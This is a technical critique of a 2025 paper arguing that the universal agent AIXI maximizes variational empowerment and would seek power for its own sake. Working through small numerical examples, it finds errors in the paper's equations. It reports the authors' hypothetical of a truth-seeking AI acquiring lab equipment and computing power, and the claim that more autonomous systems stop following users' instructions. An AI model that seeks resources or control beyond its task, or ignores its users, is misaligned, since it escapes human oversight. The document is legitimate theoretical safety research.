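# Hayashi and Takahashi's claim that universal AI maximizes variational empowerment

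## Universal agents, empowerment and what the paper claims

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes its expected reward, averaged over every environment a computer program could generate. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that this agent also maximizes variational empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions control what happens next. They conclude that such an agent would seek power for its own sake, as well as for the reward that power brings.

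No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, so nobody can build it. Theorists use Marcus Hutter's model as an upper limit on what an agent could do, so a result about AIXI might be relevant to very capable AI in general. Writers on AI safety have usually explained power-seeking as instrumental, meaning that an agent gathers resources or avoids shutdown because doing so helps it reach some other goal. Hayashi and Takahashi add an intrinsic motive. They illustrate it with an agent that must choose between two regions that give the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They write that an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, while an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region where it has more control. They extend the worry about power-seeking to an AI scientist that wants only scientific truth.

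The paper also connects AIXI with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep its prediction errors low. However, the paper's conclusion about power depends on empowerment.

Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi both work at the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese AI safety organisation. Takahashi also works at the research institute RIKEN and at Keio University. The two posted their nine-page, purely theoretical paper on the preprint server arXiv on 20 February 2025 and revised it on 3 March. It then became a chapter in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the proceedings of AGI-25, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) held in Reykjavik in August 2025. According to the publisher, the editors selected 72 full papers from 179 submissions after review.

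Hayashi and Takahashi have restated the claim several times. *Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives it in plain language and suggests that a truth-seeking AI might try to secure more laboratory equipment and computing power to widen its range of actions. *On the Controllability of AGI* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2025), a technical report for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, repeats the claim. Hayashi (2025) goes furthest in *20250529_AGI開発のジレンマ* ("The dilemma of AGI development"), slides for the society's conference that May. He argues that no agent can reach AIXI without maximizing empowerment, so AGI developers will have to make their systems more autonomous, and that more autonomous systems tend to stop following their users' instructions.

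Other researchers have published little about the paper, and there seems to be no published critique of its derivation. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, cite it once, in a list of work on empowerment, and do not assess its argument. The LessWrong explainer drew one short, favourable comment.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

Both agents in the argument belong to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history h is the record of all past actions and percepts. A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after each history, and an environment gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected sum of its future rewards,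 with later rewards counting for less. Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a after history h and then following the policy.

AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a weight on every computable environment, typically with more weight on the simpler ones. After each percept it applies Bayes' rule, which raises the weights of the environments that made the percept likely and lowers the rest. The weighted average of all these environments is itself an environment, called ξ. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value under ξ, assuming that it will also choose optimally at every later step:

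AIXI's action = the action a that maximizes Q\*(h, a) under ξ

The star marks the assumption of optimal choices later on, and the optimal policy π\* is the policy that AIXI follows.

Equation 1 in the March version of Hayashi and Takahashi's paper averages and maximizes in the wrong order. It finds the best achievable value in each environment and then averages those values, when it should average each policy's value across environments and then choose the best policy. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors, with equal weight on each. The agent can take a sure 0.6 now, or walk to the doors and open one. The best policy for each environment opens the correct door, so Equation 1 gives walking a value of 1 (ignoring the delay). AIXI has no information about which door is correct, so walking is worth 0.5 to it and it takes the 0.6. Equation 2 gives the standard definition, which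 the later steps of the argument use.

Finding AIXI's action takes an enormous search, because the value of an action today depends on the best action tomorrow, which depends on the best action the day after. With only two actions and two possible percepts, a plan ten steps deep already has to cover 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible futures. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, wanted a universal agent that learns its way to good behaviour instead. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the environment mixture ξ and adds a second mixture, this time over policies:

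ζ(a | h) = the sum over all candidate policies π of ω(π | h) × π(a | h)

The agent learns to predict its own actions, because the weight ω(π | h) depends on how well policy π has predicted the agent's past actions. If two candidate policies have equal weight and give some action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the mixture policy ζ gives that action a probability of 0.6. If the agent takes the action, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.75 and 0.25. If each policy then gives the action the same probability as before, ζ gives it a probability of 0.75 at the next step.

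Self-AIXI then chooses its action by a rule that Catt and colleagues state as their Definition 10:

Self-AIXI's action = the action a that maximizes Q(h, a) under ξ and ζ

The rule has no other terms, such as a bonus for exploring or a penalty for departing from AIXI's policy. The agent picks the action that would be best now if it then acted as ζ predicts.

Self-AIXI avoids the search by evaluating one fixed prediction of its future behaviour instead of working out the best future behaviour. By its own estimate, the action it picks is at least as good as what ζ would have done on average. ζ then updates on that action, so the next evaluation starts from a slightly better prediction. Self-AIXI relies on many of these small improvements instead of one huge plan. Catt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the expected gap in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero. Self-AIXI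 is still uncomputable if its mixtures range over all programs.

They also ran a small experiment with computable stand-ins for the two agents. Both stand-ins learned a model of the environment and simulated possible futures, 500 of them per decision. The stand-in for AIXI filled in its own later actions at random during these simulations, and the stand-in for Self-AIXI filled them in with a learned prediction of its own behaviour. After 10,000 steps the self-predicting agent was ahead in three of five simple environments:

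| Environment | AIXI approximation | Self-AIXI approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The figures are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps, and Catt and colleagues count the last two environments as ties. They made only one run in each environment, so the size of the gaps means little. Neither stand-in computed empowerment. Both kept a tree search, so the experiment tested self-prediction as a guide to search and did not test an agent that works without search.

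### Measuring control in bits

The argument needs three quantities from information theory. The first is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over all x of p(x) × log [p(x) / q(x)]

KL(p ‖ q) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. Base-2 logarithms give it in bits. Suppose AIXI's policy π\* takes some action with certainty and the mixture policy ζ gives that action probability 0.75, as in the example above. Then KL(π\* ‖ ζ) is log₂(1/0.75), about 0.42 bits. The order matters, because KL(ζ ‖ π\*) is infinite in the same case, since ζ gives some probability to actions that π\* rules out.

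Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be the agent's action and S what the agent perceives afterwards, and let H, the entropy, measure uncertainty in bits. Then

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once S is known. If an observer could work out from the result exactly what the agent had done, nothing remains and the mutual information equals H(A).

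Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, the third quantity, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted a goal that would make sense for any organism or robot, and noticed that animals, people and states often seek positions from which they could do many different things. They define empowerment as the largest mutual information an agent can create between its next n actions and what its sensor then registers. This is the capacity of a communication channel in which the agent's actions are the message sent and its later perceptions are the message received.

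An agent with four actions that lead to four distinct outcomes has an empowerment of 2 bits. If it chooses uniformly, H(A) is 2 bits and the outcome identifies the action, so the mutual information is also 2 bits, and no other way of choosing gives more. If all four actions lead to the same outcome, the outcome carries no information about the action and empowerment is 0. If two actions lead to one outcome and the other two lead to another, empowerment is 1 bit.

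Because empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent could create, it measures what the agent could do from its current state, regardless of what it then does. An agent that always takes the first of its four actions creates no mutual information, since its action is never uncertain, yet its empowerment in the first situation is still 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues stress this difference between potential and actual influence.

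Klyubin and colleagues' examples also show how much empowerment depends on perception. On an open grid where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, it can reach 61 cells in five moves, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. Adding a movable box raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can also change where the box ends up. If the agent cannot perceive the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere again. A box that cannot be moved lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks some paths. They sum up the resulting rule of behaviour as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

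### Variational empowerment

Empowerment is hard to compute outside small worlds like these. The difficult part is H(A | S), which requires the true probability of each action given what followed it, p(a | s). Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replace that probability with a decoder q(a | s), a model that guesses which actions were taken from what followed them. In their system the decoder is a neural network trained on the agent's past experience. The quantity they maximize is

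B = H(A) + the expected value of log q(A | S)

which is never larger than the mutual information. They take this lower bound from earlier work by Barber and Agakov. "Variational" refers to the method of replacing an intractable distribution with an adjustable one and then improving the fit.

The gap between the bound and the true figure has an exact form, and the derivation, which *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out line by line, is short. The mutual information I(A; S) is H(A) plus the expected value of log p(A | S). Subtract B, and H(A) cancels. What remains is the expected value of log [p(A | S) / q(A | S)], which is the KL divergence of the decoder from the true probabilities, averaged over outcomes. Hence

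B = I(A; S) − the expected value of KL( p(· | S) ‖ q(· | S) )

The bound B equals the mutual information I(A; S) minus the decoder's expected KL error. That error cannot be negative, so B cannot exceed I(A; S), and the two are equal exactly when the decoder is perfect.

In the earlier example, the agent chooses uniformly among four actions with four distinct outcomes. If the decoder assigns probability 0.7 to the action that produced each outcome and 0.1 to each of the others, the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.7, or about 1.49 bits. The true probability of the right action is 1, so the KL error is log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.51 bits, which is the gap between the bound and 2 bits. A decoder that assigns 0.25 to every action lowers the bound to 0, and one that assigns only 0.1 to the right action lowers it to about −1.32 bits, even though the agent's control over its world is unchanged.

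Variational empowerment is the maximized value of this bound. Mohamed and Rezende maximize the bound alternately over the decoder, which closes its gap to the mutual information, and over the distribution of actions, which raises the mutual information. This only measures how much control a given state offers. To make an agent seek control, they use variational empowerment as a reward, so that the agent plans towards states where it is high.

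Hayashi and Takahashi cite *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) for their own formula. That paper applies the same bound to goals or skills instead of single actions. Hayashi and Takahashi apply it to sequences of k actions and the resulting history (Equations 16 to 19). They use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

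### The argument

Hayashi and Takahashi's case that AIXI maximizes variational empowerment, and therefore seeks power, has five premises:

1. Self-AIXI contains a term that measures the KL divergence of its mixture policy ζ from the optimal policy π\*.
2. That term is the decoder's error in variational empowerment, with ζ as the decoder and π\* as the true distribution that the decoder should match.
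3. The divergence vanishes as the agent learns.
4. When the divergence vanishes, variational empowerment is at its maximum.
5. An agent that maximizes variational empowerment seeks out states in which it has a high degree of control.

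## From a term about policies to a term about control

If premises 1 and 2 both hold, an agent that learns to act like AIXI also raises its variational empowerment. Each premise rests on a few lines of algebra that a reader can check with small numbers.

### The term added to Self-AIXI

Hayashi and Takahashi start from the problem of exploration. AIXI evaluates every possible future, so it can work out when exploring is worthwhile. An agent that learns without this search might settle too early for mediocre behaviour. They therefore want something that steers it towards the optimal policy, and Equation 10 of the March version supplies it:

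Self-AIXI's action = the action a that maximizes Q(h, a) − λ × ln [π\*(a | h) / ζ(a | h)]

Q is still the value under ξ and ζ, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the new term. The average of the logarithm over the actions of π\* is KL(π\* ‖ ζ). Equation 15 adds λ times this divergence to an overall objective for the agent.

Hayashi and Takahashi call the term one of Self-AIXI's "established terms" in their abstract. In their LessWrong explainer, they likewise present it as part of the agent's rule for choosing actions and as the core of the paper. Hayashi writes in his slides that Self-AIXI's reward function includes maximizing empowerment.

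However, Catt and colleagues' rule for Self-AIXI maximizes only Q. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge this directly below Equation 10, noting that setting λ to 0 recovers the original agent. In their appendix, they propose the term as an addition to the standard rule. So premise 1 is true of their modified agent but not of the original.

The difference matters because Catt and colleagues proved their convergence theorem for the agent without the term. Hayashi and Takahashi argue informally that the theorem still holds with the term added, because the term vanishes once ζ equals π\*. They do not prove this for the new rule, which also has a problem with its sign.

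### The sign of λ

With λ positive, Equation 10 pushes the agent away from AIXI's policy. Suppose π\* goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while ζ gives each direction 0.5. The logarithm is ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59, for left and ln(0.1/0.5), about −1.61, for right. With λ = 1, the rule subtracts 0.59 from the score of going left and adds 1.61 to the score of going right. The agent would now go left only if the value of left exceeded that of right by about 2.2, which is impossible because Catt and colleagues scale values to lie between 0 and 1. So the agent goes right, and updating ζ on that action raises the probability it gives to going right.

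AIXI normally takes one action with certainty, which makes the problem worse. If π\* gives an action probability 0, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, and subtracting it yields an infinite bonus. The agent then prefers any action that AIXI would never take, as long as ζ gives that action a nonzero probability.

Hayashi and Takahashi reach a different conclusion about this case in Appendix A.2. They write that when π\* is deterministic, the term can be the same for every action, so the rule reduces to the original one. That is correct for KL(π\* ‖ ζ), which sums over all actions and so has a single value at each history. Subtracting that value from every action's score doesn't change which action scores highest. But Equation 10 contains a separate logarithm for each action. If ζ gives AIXI's action a probability of 0.75, the logarithm is about 0.29 for that action and minus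 infinity for the others.

The appendix also introduces the coefficient λ as positive and later describes it as negative. Hayashi and Takahashi explain that the rule penalizes actions to which ζ gives too much probability compared with π\*, which requires a negative λ. But Equation 15 is built from a negative log-likelihood, which a learner normally minimizes, so λ must be positive there if a smaller divergence is to count as an improvement.

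Making λ negative in Equation 10 fixes the direction, but then the agent has to know π\* already. To compute π\*(a | h), it would have to carry out the search that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid. If π\* is deterministic, even a tiny negative λ gives every action except AIXI's a score of minus infinity, so the agent would copy AIXI from its first step, regardless of its own value estimates. Hayashi and Takahashi mention the agent's "current guess" of π\*, which would be more realistic, but they do not define it, and the equation uses π\* itself.

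A better defence of premise 1 does not need Equation 10. Self-AIXI updates ζ by Bayes' rule on its own actions, so a divergence shrinks without any explicit term. Catt and colleagues prove in their Lemma 14 that ζ's predictions of the agent's future approach the truth if the candidate policies include the one the agent follows.

Let ω be the starting weight of the agent's own policy. The mixture ζ gives any sequence of actions at least ω times the probability that this policy gives it. Taking logarithms and averaging shows that the expected KL divergences of ζ from the agent's policy, summed over the agent's whole life, are at most log₂(1/ω). For example, a starting weight of 1/1,024 limits the sum to 10 bits. Because the sum is finite, the expected divergence per step must tend to zero.

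But this bound is on the divergence from the agent's own policy, and it holds for every candidate policy, including terrible ones. Suppose an agent always turns left where AIXI would always turn right, and ζ starts with equal weights on "always left" and "always right". After a single left turn, ζ predicts left with certainty, so its divergence from the agent's policy is zero and its divergence from π\* is infinite. Bayesian updating teaches the agent to predict its own actions, but it doesn't ensure that those actions match AIXI's.

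### Policies in place of a decoder

For premise 2, grant that Self-AIXI has the term. Hayashi and Takahashi consider the agent's next k actions, written z, and the history h′ that exists after them. They define empowerment (Equations 16 and 17) as

the maximum, over ways of choosing z, of the expected value of ln [p(z | h′) / p(z | h)]

The denominator is the probability of the actions before anything has followed from them, and the numerator is their probability in the light of what followed. Equations 18 and 19 put a decoder q(z | h′) in the numerator, which gives variational empowerment. Then come the two substitutions on which the premise depends:

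p(z | h′) = the product of π\*(aᵢ | hᵢ) over the k actions (Equation 20)

q(z | h′) = the product of ζ(aᵢ | hᵢ) over the k actions (Equation 21)

Here hᵢ is the history just before action aᵢ. With these in place, the expected value of ln [q(z | h′) / p(z | h′)] is minus the sum of the divergences KL(π\* ‖ ζ) at the k steps (Equation 22). Splitting the logarithm in the definition (Equation 23) leads to Equation 24:

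variational empowerment = empowerment − the expected sum of KL(π\* ‖ ζ) over the k steps

The printed equation also maximizes over q, which minimizes the divergences. So a better match between ζ and π\* seems to mean more variational empowerment.

The problem is in Equation 20. The left side is the probability that the agent took certain actions, given everything that followed, while the right side is the probability that the agent will take them, with each action predicted only from what came before it. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to switch a lamp on or off, so its policy gives "on" a probability of 0.5. Someone who then sees the lamp shining gives "on" a probability of 1. Using Bayes' rule to get from 0.5 to 1 requires the probability that the lamp shines after each action, which is a property of the environment that Equation 20 has no term for.

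Hayashi and Takahashi justify the substitutions with Equations 7 and 14, which use a softmax to turn the values of actions into probabilities. A softmax gives higher-valued actions exponentially more probability. Those equations also use only the history before the action, and they don't produce π\*. For two actions with values 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, while π\* gives 1 and 0.

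Earlier work on variational empowerment treats policies and decoders separately. Mohamed and Rezende's decoder is also a product with one factor per action, but every factor takes the final state as an input. They distinguish the distribution of actions used to measure empowerment from the policy the agent follows. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the paper Hayashi and Takahashi cite for their formula, trains the policy and decoder in alternating steps. The decoder learns to recognize a goal or skill from the states the agent reaches, and the policy learns by reinforcement to reach states from which the decoder can recognize it.

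A single action is enough to test the substitution. If the agent draws its action from π\*, Equation 20 makes the numerator π\*(a | h). The denominator, the probability of the action beforehand, is also π\*(a | h). The logarithm of their ratio is 0, so the mutual information is zero in every environment, including the one with the lamp. Drawing the action from another distribution p cannot make it positive, because the expected value of ln [π\*(a | h) / p(a | h)] is −KL(p ‖ π\*), which is never above zero. One-step empowerment is therefore zero everywhere, and Equation 24 reduces to −KL(π\* ‖ ζ), which measures how well ζ imitates π\* and does not measure control.

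### The reverse of empowerment

With several actions, the numerator and denominator can differ because later actions may depend on percepts that arrive between actions. The numerator conditions on those percepts, while the denominator averages over them. The expected logarithm of the ratio therefore measures how much the percepts influence the actions, whereas empowerment concerns the actions' influence on the percepts.

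James Massey's directed information separates the two directions. It measures how much one sequence so far reduces uncertainty about the next element of a second sequence, given the second's own past. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) sets out Massey's conservation law, under which the directed information from actions to percepts and that from percepts to later actions add up to the mutual information between the two sequences.

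Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) apply this to agents in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. Following earlier work by Capdepuy, they define empowerment as the largest directed information from actions to observations that an agent could create. They call the flow from observations to actions plasticity, meaning an agent's capacity to be shaped by what it observes. In these terms, Equation 20 turns the formula for empowerment into a formula for the plasticity of π\*.

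Two small environments show how much these can differ. In the first, the agent waits for one step while the environment tosses a fair coin, then presses "heads" or "tails" to match what it saw. Its actions don't affect any percept or reward, so every policy is optimal and π\* may be this one. The numerator is 1, since π\* fixes both actions once the toss is known, and the denominator is 1/2. In the second environment, the agent twice switches a lamp on or off at random and ignores the result. Rewards are again equal, so this policy is also optimal. The numerator and denominator are both 1/4.

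| Environment | Result using Equation 20 | Actual empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a coin toss | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Switching a lamp twice | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The error in Equation 20 also has an exact size, if percepts alone count as the outcome. Tsur and colleagues factor the joint probability of two interacting sequences into two products. For an agent, one product contains the policy's probabilities for the actions, and the other contains the environment's probabilities for the percepts. By Bayes' rule, the true probability of the actions given the percepts is

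(policy's product × environment's product) / the overall probability of the percepts

Equation 20 keeps only the policy's product, which is correct when the other two quantities cancel. They cancel only if the actions make no difference to the percepts. Otherwise, the average logarithm of the discrepancy is the directed information from actions to percepts, so using a policy as a decoder subtracts exactly the quantity that empowerment is supposed to measure. In the lamp example, the true probability is 1 and the policy's product is 1/4, so the error is 2 bits, which is all the control the agent has.

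Abel and colleagues prove results that make the mix-up more serious. An agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, and this plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment. The open grid of Klyubin and colleagues is deterministic, so Equation 20 would give 0 there, although empowerment over five moves is about 5.93 bits. Abel and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the sum of an agent's plasticity and the influence it actually exerts over the same period. An agent whose plasticity reaches this limit exerts no influence. Maximizing the quantity in Equation 20 could therefore reduce the agent's control.

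### Actions as part of the outcome

The definition of empowerment in Equations 16 and 17 has a separate fault. Hayashi and Takahashi take the outcome to be the whole later history h′, and a history is a record of actions as well as percepts. Anyone who has h′ can simply read off what the agent did. The true p(z | h′) is therefore always 1, and the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the actions beforehand. That uncertainty is greatest when the agent chooses uniformly, so with |A| actions available at each step

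empowerment = k × ln |A|

in every state of every environment. On the grid, with five options per move, five moves would give 5 × log₂ 5, or about 11.6 bits, wherever the agent stands and whether or not there is a box to push. An agent in a sealed room where nothing responds would have as much empowerment as one at a control panel with the same number of buttons. A quantity that is the same everywhere cannot give an agent a reason to prefer one state over another.

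This reading provides the best defence of Equation 20. Suppose π\* is deterministic and the agent follows it. The product of π\*'s probabilities for the actions taken is 1, and p(z | h′) is also 1, so the equation is true, but only because the outcome already includes what is being inferred from it. Before the agent acts, the only uncertainty about what it will do comes from the percepts it will respond to, so the resulting mutual information is plasticity again. The equation also fails if the agent takes any action that π\* would not take, and computing empowerment requires considering such actions.

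Counting only percepts as the outcome, as Klyubin and colleagues did, removes the triviality. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) do the same in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, whose framework covers empowerment and active inference and has a link to universal reinforcement learning. They measure the capacity from a sequence of actions to the sensor value that follows it, with the hypothetical actions chosen in advance so that they can't respond to percepts along the way. This restriction matters because the agent that copies a coin toss has 1 bit of mutual information between its actions and its percepts, even though it controls nothing. If the actions may respond to percepts, directed information is needed to exclude that bit.

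Biehl and colleagues treat empowerment as one of several objectives a designer can give an agent, separate from how the agent learns and selects actions. Their empowerment-seeking agent chooses actions by how much empowerment it would have after carrying them out.

Counting only percepts also removes the defence of Equation 20, because an observer can no longer read the actions from the record. The decoder must infer them from their effects, which requires knowing how the environment responds.

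### What survives of Equation 24

Equation 24 has the form of the standard identity for variational empowerment, in which the bound equals the mutual information minus the decoder's error. It is correct if q is a true decoder and p(z | h′) is the true probability of the actions given their effects. The error can still be written as a sum over the k steps, with each term comparing the true probability of an action with the decoder's guess, given the outcome and the earlier actions.

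Both parts of the identity must also use the same distribution of actions. Hayashi and Takahashi combine an error measured under π\* with the maximum mutual information over all action distributions. If AIXI always switches the lamp on, the mutual information under π\* is 0 bits, but the maximum is 1 bit.

The identity, when stated correctly, does not link the decoder's error to KL(π\* ‖ ζ). Suppose the lamp gives a reward whenever it is on, so AIXI always switches it on, while another agent presses at random and ζ correctly predicts this. KL(π\* ‖ ζ) is 1 bit, but a good decoder makes no error because the lamp reveals every action. If the agent then learns to act like AIXI, and ζ learns to predict this, the divergence falls to zero, while the empowerment available at the switch stays at 1 bit.

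## From a vanishing divergence to a drive for control

Even if Self-AIXI contained the term KL(π\* ‖ ζ) and that term were the decoder's error, the claim would still require that the divergence vanish as the agent learns, that variational empowerment then be at its maximum, and that an agent at that maximum seek control.

### Whether Self-AIXI catches up with AIXI

Hayashi and Takahashi base premise 3 on the convergence theorem of Catt and colleagues, which they restate as Equation 31. According to the theorem, the expected gap in value under ξ between Self-AIXI and AIXI tends to zero along the histories that Self-AIXI generates.

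Hayashi and Takahashi mention that the environment mixture must include the true environment and that the candidate policies must include π\*. But the proof by Catt and colleagues also requires that the candidate policies include Self-AIXI's own policy, and that this policy be "sensible off-policy".

Including the agent's own policy in the list of candidates is difficult because Self-AIXI's policy depends on ζ, which depends on the list. Adding the policy changes ζ, which may change the policy. Catt and colleagues left open which lists avoid this problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle.

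A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering with a fair coin toss, which makes the probability exactly one half. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies computable with such an oracle include a Self-AIXI policy whose candidates are those same policies. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also solve the problem with reflective oracles, so this condition is no longer an obstacle.

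The off-policy condition is a much bigger problem. An agent's shortfall is the value it loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. On average, the largest shortfall that any next action could lead to must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent actually takes, where γ is the discount per step. With γ = 0.9, it can be at most about 11% larger. The agent must therefore behave almost as well after actions it never takes as after those it does.

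*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. An agent wants to cross from one island to another. It swims well, but it isn't certain that, once in the water, it would choose to swim rather than sink. It might therefore stay on shore forever and never find out that it would have swum. Wyeth writes that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", because it amounts to knowing that the agent would swim although it has never jumped in.

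Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved a general form of this conjecture by constructing a counterexample with the standard kind of prior, which favours short programs. In their environment, always choosing "up" is worth R, and the value of always choosing "down" approaches 1. The counterexample for Self-AIXI requires R to lie between γ² and γ, such as 0.85 when γ = 0.9. The mixture policy ζ predicts that the agent would soon return to "up" if it tried "down", so trying "down" seems worse than staying with "up". Self-AIXI therefore chooses "up" forever and gets 0.85, while AIXI chooses "down".

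The agent in this example gives almost all its weight to the correct environment from the start. It fails because it mispredicts its own behaviour, and more experience doesn't help. Each "up" raises the probability ζ assigns to the next "up", so KL(π\* ‖ ζ) grows without limit.

Meulemans and colleagues had to choose a special programming language to measure program length, so their example doesn't show that Self-AIXI usually fails. But Wyeth and colleagues point out that nobody had shown that the off-policy condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

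In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the condition by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI occasionally acts at random, so it sometimes jumps into the water and learns what it does next. If the candidate policies include the agent's own, the agent's value eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable. The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random.

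But the randomness keeps the divergence above zero. If the agent chooses at random among four actions in a tenth of its steps, it takes its preferred action with probability 0.925. Even if that is always the action AIXI would take, and ζ predicts the agent perfectly, KL(π\* ‖ ζ) stays at log₂(1/0.925), or about 0.11 bits per step.

Hayashi and Takahashi's formula for Q, Equation 11, contains a smaller error. It repeats a formula from Catt and colleagues that, as Wyeth and colleagues noticed, doesn't update ζ's weights on the action being considered. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies two steps to the left, and ζ gives equal weight to "always left" and "always right". After one step left, only "always left" fits the record, so ζ predicts that the agent will reach the prize. Going left is therefore worth 1, ignoring the delay. Equation 11 keeps the old weights and gives 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues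 think this formula was probably unintended, since it conflicts with the rest of Catt and colleagues' paper.

### Equal values, different policies

Even if Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's, premise 3 doesn't follow, because the theorem is about values and the premise is about policies.

Suppose two levers each give a reward of 0.9 at every step. AIXI breaks the tie by always pulling the left lever, and Self-AIXI always pulls the right one. They receive the same reward, so the gap in Equation 31 is zero from the start. But as ζ learns that Self-AIXI pulls the right lever, it gives the left lever a lower probability, and KL(π\* ‖ ζ) grows. It is about 6.6 bits when that probability is 0.01 and about 10 bits when it is 0.001.

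A shared rule for breaking ties would solve this case, but not one where the left lever pays 1/t more than the right one at step t. An agent that always pulls the right lever loses less and less, so its gap in value tends to zero, but it never does what AIXI would do. Convergence in value therefore cannot guarantee that the divergence vanishes, even without exact ties.

### The two objectives

Hayashi and Takahashi also argue for premise 3 by comparing the two agents' objectives. They define AIXI's objective as the average of −ln p(a | h), where p is the softmax of AIXI's action values from Equation 5 (Equation 8). They define Self-AIXI's objective in the same way, using a softmax q of its own action values, but add λ × KL(π\* ‖ ζ) (Equation 15). They then state that the objectives differ by λ × KL(π\* ‖ ζ) and that this difference tends to zero (Equation 32).

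The average of −ln p is the entropy of p, so the actual difference is

AIXI's objective − Self-AIXI's objective = H(p) − H(q) − λ × KL(π\* ‖ ζ)

Equation 32 leaves out H(p) − H(q). If AIXI's softmax gives two actions equal probability and Self-AIXI's gives them 0.73 and 0.27, H(p) is about 0.69 nats and H(q) is about 0.58 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With λ = 1 and a divergence of 0.11 nats, the two objectives are equal even though the divergence is not zero.

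Hayashi and Takahashi state without proof that the objectives converge as learning progresses, and infer from this that the divergence vanishes. Equation 31 cannot supply the missing proof, because these objectives do not measure value. For example, the entropy of the softmax over two actions is 0.69 nats whether both are worth 0.9 or both are worth 0.1.

The softmax causes another problem. Just below Equation 22, Hayashi and Takahashi identify π\* with p, which elsewhere they define as the softmax. But their agent takes the highest-scoring action, and ζ learns to predict that. In the earlier example of two actions worth 1 and 0, ζ moves away from the softmax probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 as it becomes more confident that the agent will take the better action:

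| Probabilities under ζ | KL(softmax ‖ ζ) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.11 nats |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.66 nats |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 1.28 nats |

On this reading, the divergence grows because the agent is learning. It could vanish if the agent also drew its actions from the softmax, but then the agent would choose the worthless action 27% of the time and would not behave like AIXI.

### Measuring control and seeking it

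We can now grant premise 3 as well. Hayashi and Takahashi repeat their formula for variational empowerment (Equation 24) as Equation 33. They conclude that each reduction in the divergence raises variational empowerment and so leads the agent to discover strategies that give it more control.

The maximization in Equation 33 adjusts only the decoder. A perfect decoder makes the bound equal to the empowerment of the agent's current state, but nothing in the equation gives the agent a reason to go to a state with more empowerment.

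Suppose an agent must choose permanently between a sealed room and a workshop, and knows the outcomes and rewards in each. In the sealed room, all four available actions lead to the same percept and a reward of 0.9 per step. In the workshop, the four actions lead to four distinct states, each with a reward of 0.5 per step.

| | Sealed room | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 0.9 | 0.5 |
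| Empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Variational empowerment with a perfect decoder | 0 bits | 2 bits |

AIXI and Self-AIXI both go left. Self-AIXI does so whatever ζ predicts about its later actions, because those actions don't affect the reward on either side. If both agents use the same rule to break the tie among the four actions in the room, ζ comes to match π\* exactly. The divergence is then zero, and the decoder's bound is as high as it can be in that state. Self-AIXI now behaves identically to AIXI but has no control over anything it perceives.

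Variational empowerment can fall even while the decoder improves. The imperfect decoder described earlier, which gives the right action a probability of 0.7, would yield about 1.49 bits in the workshop. If the agent perfects its decoder and moves to the room, its error falls from 0.51 bits to zero, but its variational empowerment also falls to zero.

So premise 4 holds if "maximum" means the maximum over decoders in a given state. But premise 5 requires an agent that maximizes empowerment over states, and the argument doesn't show that AIXI does this.

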